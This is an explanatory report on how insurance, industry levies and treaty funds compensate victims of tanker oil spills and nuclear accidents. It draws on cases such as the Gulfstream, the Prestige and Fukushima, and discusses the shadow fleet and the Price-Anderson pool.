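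Every member state therefore relies on the state of registry to check the insurer's finances, and must accept the certificate it issues. A nuclear plant is easier to control because it stays in one country, where the government that licenses it also sets the amount of cover, approves the insurance and can close the plant. Under the Paris Convention, that government must also pay claims, up to the operator's limit, if the insurance is missing or insufficient. The CLC places no such duty on the state of registry, so a state that checks insurers carelessly does not have to cover the claims they fail to pay.

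### Sharing a risk that one insurer would refuse

Few insurers would want to cover the full liability of a large tanker, or of any reactor, alone. Shipowners insure each other through P&I clubs, which can ask members for more money after a bad year. The main clubs share their largest claims through the International Group of P&I Associations. In recent years a club has paid the first 10 million US dollars of a claim, all the clubs together have shared the next 90 million, and reinsurance they buy jointly has covered amounts above that, up to 1 billion dollars for oil pollution.

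Under this arrangement, if the 100,000-ton tanker in the example caused a spill that used up its whole 93-million-dollar limit, its own club would pay 10 million dollars and the clubs together would share the other 83 million. The claim would not reach the reinsurers or endanger any club, and shipowners all over the world would pay a little towards it.

Nuclear risk is harder to insure because there are only a few hundred power reactors in the world, so there are few premiums to collect, and serious accidents have been too rare to show what a fair premium is. One accident could also produce claims under thousands of ordinary policies. The insurers in a country therefore form a national pool. Each commits a fixed sum to nuclear risks, and the pool issues a single policy to the operator and passes part of the risk to pools abroad. Members generally keep their own share instead of reinsuring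 it, and ordinary household and business policies exclude nuclear damage. An insurer then knows that it can lose no more than its commitment to the pool, because the same accident will not also bring it claims through reinsurance or ordinary policies.

The size of the insurance pool limits how much insurance a legislature can require. In Germany, insurers cover only about a tenth of the required €2.5 billion, and the companies that own the reactors guarantee the rest for one another. Insurers have also been reluctant to cover injuries that appear decades after an accident, so the state's duty to make up missing insurance is important for those claims.

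### Insurers that do not pay

An insurance certificate is useless if the insurer has no money or refuses to pay. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*, an account of meetings in November 2025, describes several such cases.

The tanker *Alfa I* sank near Piraeus in 2012. The 1992 Fund paid the main clean-up contractor €12 million and tried to recover the owner's share, about €5.26 million, from the insurer. In 2018 the Bank of Greece revoked the insurer's licence and put it into liquidation. The Fund won in the Greek Supreme Court and established its right to force the sale of the insurer's buildings. By late 2025 two of them had buyers, at a combined price of about €575,000, roughly a tenth of the debt.

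The *Nesa R3*, a small tanker carrying bitumen, sank off Oman in 2013, and the owner and its insurer, the Indian Ocean P&I Club, refused to pay. In 2023 an appeal court in Muscat ordered them to reimburse the Fund for about 3.5 million Omani rials. The insurer objected, and the case went back to the appeal court, where it was still pending in November 2025. By then the Fund's own investigation had found that the Fund was unlikely to recover anything. As the CLC intended, the Fund could sue the insurer directly, and it won at first, but the claim did not produce any money. Despite its name, the insurer was not a member of the International Group, whose clubs share claims.

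The *Amnah* case shows that a certificate does not guarantee that an insurer will pay. The *Amnah*, a Comoros-flagged container ship, sank at its berth in the Turkish port of Ambarlı in December 2024. It came under the 2001 Bunkers Convention, a separate treaty on spills of ships' fuel that uses the same kind of certificate. The Comoros had issued one based on a policy from a Chilean company, Los Andes de Protección de Indemnización. The harbour master's office made the check that an official could reasonably make, and confirmed the policy on the company's website. The company then denied that the policy existed and paid nothing, and the port operator removed the wreck with its own resources.

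The barge *Gulfstream* had no insurer when it capsized and sank off Tobago in February 2024, spilling an estimated 4,650 tonnes of fuel oil, some of which reached Bonaire. No one has established which flag it flew or who really owned it. Angola arrested the tug linked to the barge, the *Solo Creed*, for another offence in May 2024, but the tug escaped in November. According to the IOPC Funds' *Record of Decisions of the November 2025 Sessions* (2025), the Tanzanian registry listed the tug's owner as an individual living in Panama. Panama replied that its tax records showed the individual as a foreigner, and that the tug was not on its ship register. By the end of 2025 the 1992 Fund, which oil companies finance, had paid victims about 44 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars (some 6.5 million US dollars), including the part that an insurer should have paid.

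### Sanctions and the shadow fleet

Until 2022, missing insurance was mostly a problem with small vessels. Sanctions on Russian oil have extended it to large tankers. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the G7, the European Union and Australia barred their insurers and shipping companies from serving cargoes of Russian crude sold above a price cap, so many clubs in the International Group could no longer insure ships as they had before. Owners who wanted to keep carrying the oil outside the rules turned to older ships, obscure insurers and lax or fictitious registries. These ships are known as the shadow fleet or dark fleet.

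*The Potential Impact of Sanctions on the International Liability and Compensation Regime*, a paper by the IOPC Funds secretariat (April 2026), puts the fleet at between 600 and 1,100 vessels, and about 520 vessels appeared as falsely flagged in an IMO database. The paper also cites a research centre's count of 113 vessels that carried about 11 million tonnes of Russian oil under false flags in the first nine months of 2025. A false flag undermines the certificate system at its second step, because if a ship is not on the register its papers name, no government has checked its insurer and there is no issuing state to consult.

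Port checks do not catch these ships either, unless the ships call at a port in a state that enforces the rules. Member states have no duty to check tankers that only pass their coasts. A ship can load in Russia, sail past Finland and Denmark and unload in Asia without being inspected by the countries that a spill on the way would pollute. In January 2026 two shadow-fleet tankers carrying 48,000 and 116,000 cubic metres of crude got into difficulty in the Mediterranean. One was under a false flag and had no clear owner. According to the secretariat's paper, serious pollution would have been likely without the tugs that went to their aid.

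Sanctions can also stop a willing insurer from paying. A sanctioned insurer may be unable to deposit the limitation amount with a court or open a bank account to pay claims. In February 2026 the United Kingdom sanctioned an insurer for covering the shadow fleet. The sanctions were meant to hinder the fleet's trade, but they may also make it harder for victims of pollution from those ships to collect on the insurer's policies.

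The 1992 Fund might then have to pay the owner's share as well as its own. Its convention has no exemption for sanctioned cargoes, and the secretariat holds that the Fund, as an intergovernmental body, is not itself subject to sanctions laws. Insurance Day's *Oil industry scheme may have to pay for uninsured shadow fleet spill* reports a senior official's confirmation that the Fund would probably pay for a spill from an uninsured shadow-fleet ship, though banking restrictions could make payment difficult. Iran also told the November 2025 sessions that banking restrictions had blocked several attempts to pay its outstanding contributions to the Fund, and proposed sending the money through the United Nations Development Programme.

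The official's answer applied only if the spill did not result from hostilities. Acts of war excuse the owner and its insurer under the CLC, and they also excuse the Fund. The secretariat reports that combatants are attacking more tankers outside the usual war zones. If an attack on a loaded tanker caused a spill, coastal victims might get nothing from the owner, its insurer or the Fund, even if the ship was properly insured.

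### What governments have done about it

In November 2024 the assemblies of the two Funds adopted resolutions on the risk of uninsured and unsafe ships, prompted partly by the *Gulfstream*. They also agreed guidance for member states, which the secretariat published in March 2025. The guidance helps states investigate a spill when the cause, the registration or the insurance is unclear, and identify the people behind the ship. That should make it easier to recover money, but it does not prevent uninsured ships from causing spills.

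In its guidance on prevention, a June 2024 circular, the IMO asks states to check any insurer outside the International Group, and the insurance certificate it supplies, against a list of criteria before accepting either. The Funds have repeatedly urged members to follow the circular, but in the November 2025 debate one delegation explained that maritime authorities struggle to judge the many new insurers, and that national law may give them no clear ground for refusing a company that can legally sell insurance.

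After its experience with the *Amnah*, Türkiye asked states to share their lists of reliable insurers and suggested that the Funds could publish them on their website. Several delegations liked the idea. Others replied that the lists would quickly go out of date, might expose the Funds to liability and could look like an endorsement. One delegation feared that a list would make dubious insurers already accepted by some governments look respectable. The Director thought publishing a list would be premature, and most delegations preferred to take the matter to the IMO.

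Türkiye had already acted alone in February 2025, when it began requiring insurers of foreign ships that call at its ports to register. Insurers must have a local representative, reinsurance, an international credit rating and a way to verify policies online. Online verification had failed in the *Amnah* case, so the other requirements are probably the useful ones, since they are harder to fake than a website. If other countries do the same, however, honest insurers will have to meet different national requirements.

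Governments disagreed about the cause of the problem as well as the remedy. Russia told the meeting that the sanctions were illegal and were themselves damaging the compensation system. Its argument has some merit, because sanctions did drive reputable insurers out of part of the trade, and in early 2026 the European Union was considering a complete ban on maritime services for Russian crude. But sanctions do not oblige anyone to use a false flag or an insurer that will not pay. The governments recorded their disagreement and told the Director to keep monitoring the situation.

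Two efforts at the IMO would address the gaps more directly. One sub-committee has been working on a plan for ships to send their insurance certificates to the traffic services that monitor coastal waters, which would let a coastal state check tankers that never enter its ports. In April 2026 the IMO also approved guidelines on how states should register ships, intended to make false flags harder to use, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026). The guidelines are not binding, and the registries with the weakest checks have the least reason to adopt them.

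## Adding a pooled fund above the insurance

A pooled fund can cover losses above the liability limit and claims that an insurer leaves unpaid. Oil importers pay for the funds that cover tanker spills, governments pay for the international funds that cover reactor accidents, and US reactor owners pay for one another's accidents.

### What the oil funds add

The 1992 Fund does both, and it also pays in some cases where the owner has a complete defence, such as a spill caused by an exceptional natural disaster. Its ceiling of 203 million SDR includes whatever the owner pays, so the Fund may have to add the most when the ship is smallest. For the 100,000-ton tanker in the earlier example, with a limit of 64.5 million SDR, the Fund would add up to 138.5 million. For a tanker of less than 5,000 tons, it would add up to 198.5 million, or 44 times the owner's limit. When damage exceeds a ship's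 limit but not the ceiling, oil importers pay the excess instead of victims.

The treaty also sets a higher ceiling if enough large importers belong. The 1992 text, as reproduced by the Admiralty & Maritime Law Guide, set the normal ceiling at 135 million SDR and raised it to 200 million for any period when three member states together received at least 600 million tons of oil in a year. States later increased the two amounts to 203 million and 300.74 million SDR. The three largest receivers together took in 528 million tonnes in 2024, so the lower amount applies.

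No spill has yet needed money from the optional Supplementary Fund, which raises the total to 750 million SDR.

### How the levy works

Neither fund keeps a large reserve. According to *Contributions to the IOPC Funds* (IOPC Funds, 2025), each government reports every year which companies in its territory received more than 150,000 tonnes of contributing oil, meaning crude and heavy fuel oil that arrived by sea, and how much each one received. The assembly of member states then decides how much to collect, and the Fund invoices the companies directly. A government owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay on their behalf.

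Oil counts toward the levy each time it comes ashore after a sea voyage, so a cargo that lands at one port, continues by ship and lands at another counts twice. Oil from an offshore rig counts if a ship carried it, but transfers between ships at sea do not count. The levy is easy to check because nobody has to judge who owned the oil or what it was worth.

Contributions go into two kinds of account. The General Fund pays for administration and for the first 4 million SDR (about £4.1 million) of each spill. If a spill costs more than that, the assembly opens a separate Major Claims Fund for it. Contributions to the General Fund are based on oil received in the year before the levy, while contributions to a Major Claims Fund are based on oil received in the year before the spill, and only in states that were members when it happened.

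In November 2025 the assembly decided to collect £34.5 million. Dividing that sum by the 1.425 billion tonnes that members had reported for 2024 gives a rough price of 2.4 pence a tonne. The exact calculation uses a different tonnage for each levy and includes estimates for states that had not reported.

| Levy | Amount | Oil received in | Tonnes (millions) | Pence per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
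| General Fund | £8 million | 2024 | 1,445 | 0.55 |
| *Marine Honour* (Singapore, 2024) | £15 million | 2023 | 1,441 | 1.04 |
| *Bow Jubail* (Netherlands, 2018) | £6.5 million | 2017 | 1,547 | 0.42 |
| *Princess Empress* (Philippines, 2023) | £5 million | 2022 | 1,446 | 0.35 |
| Total | £34.5 million | | | 2.36 |

A refiner that received 10 million tonnes in each of those years would owe about £236,000. Since a tonne of crude is a little over seven barrels, the levy comes to about a third of a penny a barrel.

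The earlier base year for large spills stops companies from lowering their bill by importing less once they know that a spill will be expensive. It also spares new members from paying for old accidents. But invoices can arrive long after the spill. The *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, and the Fund made its last call for it in 2014, still based on the oil that companies received in 2001. In all, the *Prestige* cost them £119 million, or just under 9 pence a tonne.

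Because the Fund collects money before it knows the final bill, it sometimes collects too much. It raised £78 million for the *Nakhodka*, which broke up off Japan in 1997, and later returned £38.3 million. For the *Erika* it raised £118 million and returned £51.2 million. The refunds go to the same companies in proportion to what they paid. The Fund also needs money for the weeks or months between a spill and the next payment date, which is partly why the assembly raised its working capital to £19 million for 2026.

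Even a very large spill would cost importers little per tonne. If a small tanker caused damage up to the full 203 million SDR, the 1992 Fund's share would be about £203 million at the December 2025 exchange rate. Spread over the 2024 tonnage, that is 14 pence a tonne, or about 2 pence a barrel. If the Supplementary Fund also had to pay its maximum of 547 million SDR, companies in its member states would pay about another 63 pence a tonne, spread over the 889 million tonnes those states receive each year.

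### Who carries the oil levy

Contributions are uneven between countries. India's importers received 17 per cent of the contributing oil in 2024, and those of Japan and South Korea about 10 per cent each. Italy, the Netherlands, Singapore and Spain followed with between 5 and 7 per cent each, and the ten largest receiving countries together had about 72 per cent, according to the IOPC Funds. Thirty-eight member states received no contributing oil, so companies there pay nothing although people there can claim. Actual payments also depend on every state reporting its oil and collecting the money, and some do not do so.

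India's *Review of 1992 Civil Liability and Fund Conventions* (2025) asked the other states to consider a conference to revise the treaty. The paper argues that a few importing countries bear the cost of petroleum products used all over the world, and that consuming and producing countries should contribute too. It also objects that small cargoes are exempt from the insurance requirement and small receivers from the levy, although small cargoes have led to very large claims. In the Philippines, spills from the *Princess Empress* and the *Terranova*, which sank in Manila Bay in 2024, have together led to more than 80,000 claims, though each ship measured only about 500 gross tons.

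India's complaint about its own share is harder to judge. A refinery that exports its products can presumably pass some of the levy on to foreign customers, and the levy is small, at 2.4 pence a tonne. India's companies would owe about £6 million of the November 2025 total if their 2024 share applied to every levy. But none of the 15 cases open at the end of 2025 was a spill in India, so its importers were paying for accidents elsewhere.

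The delegation withdrew its paper on the opening day of the November 2025 sessions and asked to postpone the discussion. It had raised the subject in 2019, 2020 and April 2025. The treaty's final clauses, which i-law reproduces, require a conference if at least a third of the member states ask for one. With 123 members, that means 41 states, far more than the ten countries that supply most of the money. Most other members pay little or nothing and have no financial reason to reopen the question.

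The founders of the Supplementary Fund dealt with a similar imbalance by temporarily capping each country's share of the payments at 20 per cent. When the fund first collected money, in 2006, Japan's companies had received 32 per cent of the oil, and companies in the other member states paid the difference. The cap lapsed in 2010, once members' combined oil receipts had passed 1 billion tonnes. It let Japan, the largest payer, join early without bearing a third of the cost while other countries decided whether to join.

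### The *Gulfstream*

The barge *Gulfstream*, which sank off Tobago in February 2024, is a good test of whether a fund can replace the liable party altogether. Its owner was unknown, it had no insurance, and nobody had deposited a limitation amount with a court.

Most of the claims would have ended there under ordinary tort law. The 1992 Fund instead opened an office in Trinidad in June 2024 and began collecting claims for clean-up work and fishing industry losses. By November 2025, according to the IOPC Funds' *The November 2025 sessions of the governing bodies* (2025), it had received 357 claims totalling 48.5 million US dollars and assessed 236. Payments then totalled 29.8 million Trinidad and Tobago dollars.

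By the end of the year the Fund had paid about 6.5 million US dollars, and most of the amount claimed was still unpaid. The payment was almost exactly the sum an insurer would have had to provide. The barge measured just under 5,000 tons, so its owner's liability limit would have been the minimum of 4.51 million SDR.

The Fund levied £10 million on oil importers, due in March 2025, at two-thirds of a penny for each tonne they received in 2023. With the first 4 million SDR from the General Fund, this gives it about £14 million (about US$19 million) for the spill. If the experts accept much more than a third of the amount claimed, the Fund will have to ask for more. Trinidad and Tobago reported no contributing oil for 2024, so its companies currently pay nothing into the system that protects it.

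The Fund has not yet found anyone to reimburse it, and at the end of 2025 the tug that had escaped from arrest in Angola was still missing. Refiners in India and Japan with no connection to the voyage have paid for the damage, while the people who sent an uninsured barge to sea have so far paid nothing. That is a poor result for deterrence, but it did not delay the assessment of claims, because victims needed only to show that oil from a ship had caused their loss in a member state.

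### Small tankers that pay the Fund back

Under a voluntary contract, the Small Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (STOPIA), participating shipowners agree to reimburse the 1992 Fund for part of what it pays for spills from small tankers. An owner's liability and reimbursement together can total at most 20 million SDR. The agreement covers tankers of up to 29,548 gross tons, the size at which the CLC formula sets the liability limit at 20 million SDR.

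The *Terranova* is in the scheme. Its limit is 4.51 million SDR. If the damage came to 25 million, the payments would run as follows:

```
Insurer pays victims under the CLC             4.51 million SDR
1992 Fund pays victims                        20.49 million SDR
Insurer reimburses the Fund (20 - 4.51)       15.49 million SDR
Left for oil importers                         5.00 million SDR
```

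The agreement changes only how the shipping and oil industries divide the cost. Victims receive the same amount and deal with the same people. By the end of 2025 the Fund expected the *Terranova* claims to exceed 20 million SDR, so importers will probably pay something as well.

Under a sister agreement, the Tanker Oil Pollution Indemnification Agreement (TOPIA), the owner would reimburse the Supplementary Fund for half of whatever it paid for a spill. The fund has made no such payments so far, so TOPIA has not been used.

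Both agreements date from 2006, when member states had been debating whether to rewrite the conventions and raise the owners' share. Shipowners offered to pay more by contract, and the states did not amend the treaties. The contracts were much quicker to arrange than an amendment, but they bind only owners who choose to join through clubs in the International Group, so they would not have covered a barge like the *Gulfstream*. Owners had entered 7,814 ships by late 2025.

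The agreements require a review every ten years. If either shipowners or oil receivers have borne more than 60 per cent of the total cost of claims, the two industries must correct the balance. The 2016 review found that shipowners had borne 86 per cent, according to the IOPC Funds. The parties took no corrective action, on the ground that the case of the *Hebei Spirit*, a very large spill off South Korea in 2007, was still open. The next review covers claims from February 2016 to February 2026, and the International Group planned to present the results to the Funds' regular sessions in October 2026. Importers complain about their share, and shipowners can point to the 86 per cent. They can both have a case for paying less, because many spills stay within the owner's limit and never reach the Fund, while the expensive ones do.

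### Treasury money behind reactors

European governments chose public money for the upper layers of nuclear compensation. The Brussels Supplementary Convention, in the version in force since 2022, has three tiers:

1. The operator and its insurer pay at least €700 million, as the Paris Convention requires.
2. The state where the installation lies pays the amount between that sum and €1.2 billion.
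3. All member states together pay the last €300 million, up to €1.5 billion.

Each country's share of the third tier is based 65 per cent on the thermal power of its reactors and 35 per cent on the size of its economy. Countries with many reactors therefore pay the most, but those without any still contribute. Germany, which closed its last power reactors in 2023, would owe more than €20 million for an accident in France, based on the size of its economy alone. An earlier version weighted the two measures equally, so the revision shifted more of the burden to countries with reactors.

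A government can require its industry to cover the second tier. The United Kingdom's planned operator limit of €1.2 billion matches the top of that tier, so British taxpayers would fund only a share of the third tier.

The CSC also relies on governments, but its formula for contributions can work with any membership. Once the installation state has provided the first 300 million SDR (or a higher amount that it has notified in advance), the members contribute to an international fund. Article IV of the treaty sets their contributions in two parts:

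```
Reactor part = 300 SDR x megawatts of thermal power in the country
UN part      = the country's share of a sum equal to 10% of
               all members' reactor parts added together
```

The UN part depends on each country's rate of assessment, its percentage share of the United Nations budget, relative to the other members' rates. A country with ten reactors of 3,000 megawatts each would owe a reactor part of 30,000 megawatts x 300 SDR, or 9 million SDR (about 13 million US dollars), plus a modest UN part. Countries without reactors that pay the lowest UN rate owe nothing.

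No member other than the installation state can owe a larger share of all contributions than its percentage of the UN budget plus 8 points. This cap rises slightly once members' reactors exceed 625,000 megawatts. The United States pays 22 per cent of the UN budget, so it would owe at most 30 per cent of the fund for an accident elsewhere, though it has well over half of current members' reactor capacity. Like Japan's cap in the Supplementary Fund, the rule protects a large country that joins before others do. But in the CSC other members don't make up the difference, so the fund is smaller than the formula suggests until more nuclear countries join.

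Article XI reserves half of the international fund for people outside the installation state. Suppose an accident causes damage of 900 million SDR at home and 300 million abroad, the first layer and the fund each hold 300 million SDR, and the court shares each sum in proportion to the unpaid claims.

| Money | Victims at home | Victims abroad |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, 300 million | 225 million | 75 million |
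| Open half of the fund, 150 million | 112.5 million | 37.5 million |
| Reserved half of the fund, 150 million | nothing | 150 million |
| Total received | 337.5 million (38%) | 262.5 million (88%) |

Without the reservation, everyone would receive half of their loss. The rule gives a country without reactors a reason to join, because its people would be paid ahead of those living near the plant. But citizens of the installation state would have to accept a much lower rate of compensation in the middle of a disaster. Their government can avoid this by guaranteeing at least 600 million SDR itself before the accident. The reservation then no longer applies, and the whole fund is open to victims on both sides of the border.

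### The American reactor owners' pool

Under the Price-Anderson Act, the American government at first promised to cover nuclear damage above the available insurance. A 1975 amendment began to replace that promise with a pool that reactor owners must pay into, and the pool now supplies nearly all the money available for compensation.

The operator of a large power reactor must buy 500 million US dollars of liability insurance for each site, the amount required since January 2024. If an accident costs more than that, every owner of such a reactor in the country has to pay, wherever the accident happened. Each owner pays at most about 158 million dollars per reactor, a limit the regulator last adjusted for inflation in October 2023, plus a surcharge of up to 5 per cent towards claims and legal costs. With about 95 reactors in the pool, the two layers total roughly 16 billion dollars. Above that,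 the Act only requires Congress to consider what further action is needed.

The regulator can collect at most about 24.7 million dollars per reactor in one year, so the owners would pay the full amount in seven yearly instalments. This protects the owners' finances, but someone may have to lend the money if victims are to be paid quickly. Each owner must also show the regulator that it could pay one year's instalment, for example with a bond, a letter of credit or audited accounts.

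An owner of 20 reactors could owe 3.2 billion dollars for an accident at a competitor's plant, payable at almost 500 million dollars a year. The pool has never had to pay. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the worst accident at an American power plant, insurers paid about 71 million dollars, well within the first layer.

### What each payer has reason to do

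| Scheme | Who pays above the insurance | What sets each share | Has it paid claims? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 Fund | Companies that receive oil | Tonnes received | Yes, regularly |
| Supplementary Fund | Companies that receive oil, in states that join | Tonnes received, with at least 1 million counted for each state | No |
| Brussels | The installation state, then all member states | Reactor power and size of economy | No |
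| CSC | All member states | Reactor power and UN assessment | No |
| Price-Anderson | Owners of large American reactors | Same maximum for each reactor | No |

None of these formulas rewards care. An oil company that charters a badly maintained tanker pays the same levy per tonne as one that inspects every ship, and a reactor owner with a clean record pays as much into the American pool as one with repeated violations. The careless party is still liable in the layer below, but the cost of damage above the limit falls on people because they are in the same business or because their government signed a treaty.

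Payers may still have a shared interest in safety if each has enough at stake. The oil levy, at 2.4 pence a tonne spread over companies in 59 territories, is too small to change how any one of them behaves. An American reactor owner can be charged 158 million dollars per reactor for an accident at someone else's plant, and the owners are few enough to watch one another. In 1979, after Three Mile Island, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants and compares their performance. The pool was not the only reason, since an accident anywhere would also have damaged the whole industry's reputation and brought stricter regulation. But the pool did give owners a reason to care about safety at one another's plants, and it would be harder to argue that the oil levy does the same for its payers.

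The Brussels and CSC contributions are public money and cost operators nothing, so they amount to a subsidy, and a company can ignore them when deciding how much to spend on safety. However, the government that pays for the second Brussels tier also licenses and inspects the plant, and it would owe up to €500 million if its supervision failed. Other members contribute to the top tier but have no control over that supervision. A government can recover some of the cost, as the United States planned to do from its nuclear suppliers, but it has to pass a law to do so.

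Contributions from national treasuries are also easier to agree on than to collect. Signing the CSC costs a finance ministry almost nothing at first, but after an accident it would have to send money abroad at short notice, perhaps when its own people are frightened of their own reactors. No government has yet had to do this. Oil importers have paid levies for spills in other countries since the late 1970s, and the sums are too small and routine to become a political issue in most of the countries where they do business. But someone must be able to count whatever the levy is charged on, which is easy for tonnes of crude and would be harder for a levy on AI firms.

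## Checking the available money against a very large accident

Insurance and levies have been enough for most spills. But the tanker *Prestige* (2002) and the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant (2011) both caused losses far above any sum the treaties then guaranteed. Most *Prestige* victims received less than a sixth of their recognised losses from treaty money. The Fukushima victims, whom no treaty covered, have received far more compensation because the Japanese state intervened.

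### The *Prestige*

On 13 November 2002 the *Prestige*, a Bahamas-flagged tanker carrying 70,000 tonnes of fuel oil from St Petersburg to the Far East, got into difficulty off Galicia in north-western Spain. It broke in two and sank six days later, according to a summary by the Court of Appeal (2024) in London. About 63,200 tonnes of oil escaped and polluted the coasts of Spain, France and Portugal.

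Under the limits then in force, the owner's liability for a ship of 42,820 gross tons was limited to €22.8 million. The 1992 Fund brought the total available to 135 million SDR, or €171.5 million. States had already agreed to raise these amounts, but the increase took effect in November 2003, a year after the accident. By September 2005, according to the IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2005), claimants had asked for €829 million in Spain and €97 million in France, and Portugal had claimed €4.3 million.

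Spain's Supreme Court set the amount of the losses in December 2018, 16 years after the spill. After small corrections the award came to €1,439 million, which the IOPC Funds (2019) break down as follows.

| Recipient | Type of loss | € million |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish state | Pollution damage | 803.04 |
| Spanish state | Pure environmental and moral damage | 554.10 |
| French state | Pollution damage | 67.50 |
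| Individual claimants in Spain and France | Pollution damage | 14.44 |
| Total | | 1,439.08 |

The Spanish state's share is so large partly because it had offered victims its own compensation. According to Consorseguros' *Environmental liability the sinking of the vessel Prestige*, victims could claim from the economy ministry instead of the Fund, and the ministry had a public insurance body assess their losses.

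The Fund does not pay for pure environmental or moral damage, so only €885 million of the award was eligible for compensation. The treaty money covered less than a fifth of that.

### Paying everyone the same share

When accepted claims exceed the ceiling, the Fund pays every claimant the same percentage, a method known as pro-rating:

```
Level of payments = money available / total of established claims
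```

The Fund has to start paying before it knows the total losses. If it paid the earliest claimants in full, it would have nothing left for the later ones, so it assumes a high total and pays a cautious percentage of each claim. For the *Prestige* it began at 15 per cent, which allowed for losses of up to about €1.14 billion. France's environment minister condemned the decision on television as premature, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited*.

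A government can increase the share of losses that other claimants recover by agreeing to be paid last. Suppose a fund has 100 million euros, private victims have lost 200 million and the state has lost 300 million. If all claims are treated equally, everyone recovers 20 per cent of their losses. If the state is paid last, the private victims share the whole 100 million and recover 50 per cent.

France did this for the *Prestige*, as it had for the *Erika*. The Fund could therefore pay 30 per cent to French claimants who settled or won in the French courts. Claimants in the Spanish proceedings received a final rate of 15.22 per cent of their awards, with 12.65 per cent coming from the Fund and 2.57 per cent from the owner's limitation money.

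The published totals explain only part of this rate. The owner's €22.8 million is 2.57 per cent of €885 million, but dividing the Fund's money by the same total gives nearly 17 per cent, not 12.65. Anyone who uses the *Prestige* as a model for pro-rating should look at the detailed claims lists as well as the totals.

In April 2019 the Fund paid its last €27.2 million into the court in La Coruña. It kept back €804,800 for claimants in France and Portugal, so that they would not lose their share to those who had sued in Spain. The Spanish court then distributed €51.7 million, including the owner's money. By 2022 it had delivered all but about €39,000, which claimants have until 2042 to collect, according to the IOPC Funds (2022).

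The oil system has since closed much of this gap for some countries. At the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*, the 1992 Fund's current ceiling of 203 million SDR would be about €258 million. The Supplementary Fund's 750 million SDR would be about €953 million, enough to cover all the recognised pollution damage before interest. Spain and France have joined that fund, but most members of the 1992 Fund have not.

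### The judgment against the insurer

The Spanish courts also looked for money outside the treaties. In January 2016 the Supreme Court held the ship's master criminally liable and ruled that the owner could not limit its liability. It also made the insurer, the London P&I Club, liable up to its policy limit of 1 billion US dollars. But the courts kept the 1992 Fund's liability within its treaty limit, according to the CML CMI Database.

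Under the CLC an insurer can rely on the ship's liability limit even when the owner has lost it. But the claims in Spain relied on an article of the Spanish penal code that lets victims sue an offender's insurer directly. The London P&I Club (2017) complained that the court had bypassed an established convention, and it had a strong case based on the text of the CLC.

The club had begun a counter-attack in London years before. Its insurance contract sent every dispute to arbitration there under English law. It also had a "pay to be paid" clause, under which the club owed outsiders nothing until the shipowner itself had paid. The owner had not paid, so the clause would reduce the club's debt to Spain and France to zero. The two states answered that they were suing under Spanish law in a Spanish court. The dispute then went through these stages:

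| Date | Who decided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | London arbitrator | The states must arbitrate, and the club owes them nothing until the owner pays |
| March 2019 | Spanish court | The states may enforce €855 million against the club |
| June 2022 | EU Court of Justice | The London arbitration cannot block recognition of the Spanish judgment |
| Early 2023 | New London arbitrators | The states broke their duty to arbitrate and must compensate the club |
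| December 2024 | Court of Appeal, London | Spain cannot enforce its judgment in England, but the club loses its compensation |
| May 2025 | UK Supreme Court | No further appeal for Spain on enforcement |
| October 2026 | UK Supreme Court | The club regains its compensation |

The 2022 ruling did not win the case for Spain, although Insurance Journal's *Top EU Court Says Insurer Must Pay Spanish Claim* (2022) reported it as a victory. The English judge who had asked for the ruling held that it did not settle whether an arbitration award, as opposed to a court judgment, could stop recognition, and he found that this award did. Spain's attempt to reopen the point ended in May 2025, when the court ruled that it had no power to hear a second appeal, according to the UK Supreme Court's *The Kingdom of Spain (Appellant) v The London Steam-Ship Owners' Mutual Insurance*.

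The UK Supreme Court gave the latest ruling on 28 October 2026, in *The Kingdom of Spain and another (Respondents) v The London Steam-Ship Owners'*. It held unanimously that an outsider who chooses to claim under someone else's contract must also accept its arbitration clause. Suing elsewhere is then an ordinary breach of contract, for which the club can recover damages. *Full Steam Ahead* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the states must repay the club's past defence costs and, if the Spanish judgment ever forces the club to pay, must also pay it an equal sum. The ruling sets no specific amounts, according to Infobae's *El Supremo del Reino Unido reconoce a la aseguradora del 'Prestige'* (2026).

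Spain may still try to collect the €855 million in another EU country, because the English courts cannot cancel the Spanish judgment. Spain would then owe the club the same sum in England, but to collect it the club would have to find Spanish state property that immunity does not protect. Neither side can be sure of ending up with the money. Twenty-four years after the spill, the treaty payments are the only substantial sum that the shipping and oil industries have paid to victims.

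The American Bureau of Shipping, which had certified the hull, has not paid anything either. Spain sued it in New York and lost in 2012 because Spain could not show that the bureau had been reckless. France and the 1992 Fund sued it in Bordeaux, where the court ruled in February 2025 that the CLC applied and barred both claims because they came more than six years after the accident. France and the Fund have appealed, according to the IOPC Funds (2025). The Fund argues that the CLC does not govern claims against outside parties like the bureau.

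### Fukushima

When an earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant on 11 March 2011, Japan had more than 50 reactors but belonged to none of the nuclear liability treaties. Its 1961 law resembled them in most respects. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), was strictly and exclusively liable. But the law set no limit on that liability and required the operator to hold financial security of only 120 billion yen for each plant.

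Private insurers did not cover earthquakes and tsunamis, so the state had agreed to provide the security for those risks, and it paid TEPCO the 120 billion yen in November 2011. The law also exempted operators from liability after an exceptionally grave natural disaster, but the government took the view that this exemption did not apply, and TEPCO did not insist on it. TEPCO was therefore liable for all damage above the security. The claims were several times its pre-accident net assets of about 2.5 trillion yen and would have bankrupted it.

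Parliament responded in August 2011 with a law that created a public body, now named the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, to keep TEPCO solvent and able to pay. The money moves in this way:

1. The government gives the corporation special bonds that it can exchange for cash when it needs to.
2. The corporation passes the cash to TEPCO, which pays the claimants.
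3. All Japanese nuclear operators pay the corporation a yearly contribution, and TEPCO adds a further sum from its profits.
4. The corporation returns this money to the treasury, which charges no interest.

In effect, the state lends the difference between the security and the damage. But TEPCO records the money as a grant, which has kept the company from showing debts larger than its assets. In 2012 the state also put 1 trillion yen of new capital into the company and took control of it. Governments have since had to raise the ceiling on the special bonds several times.

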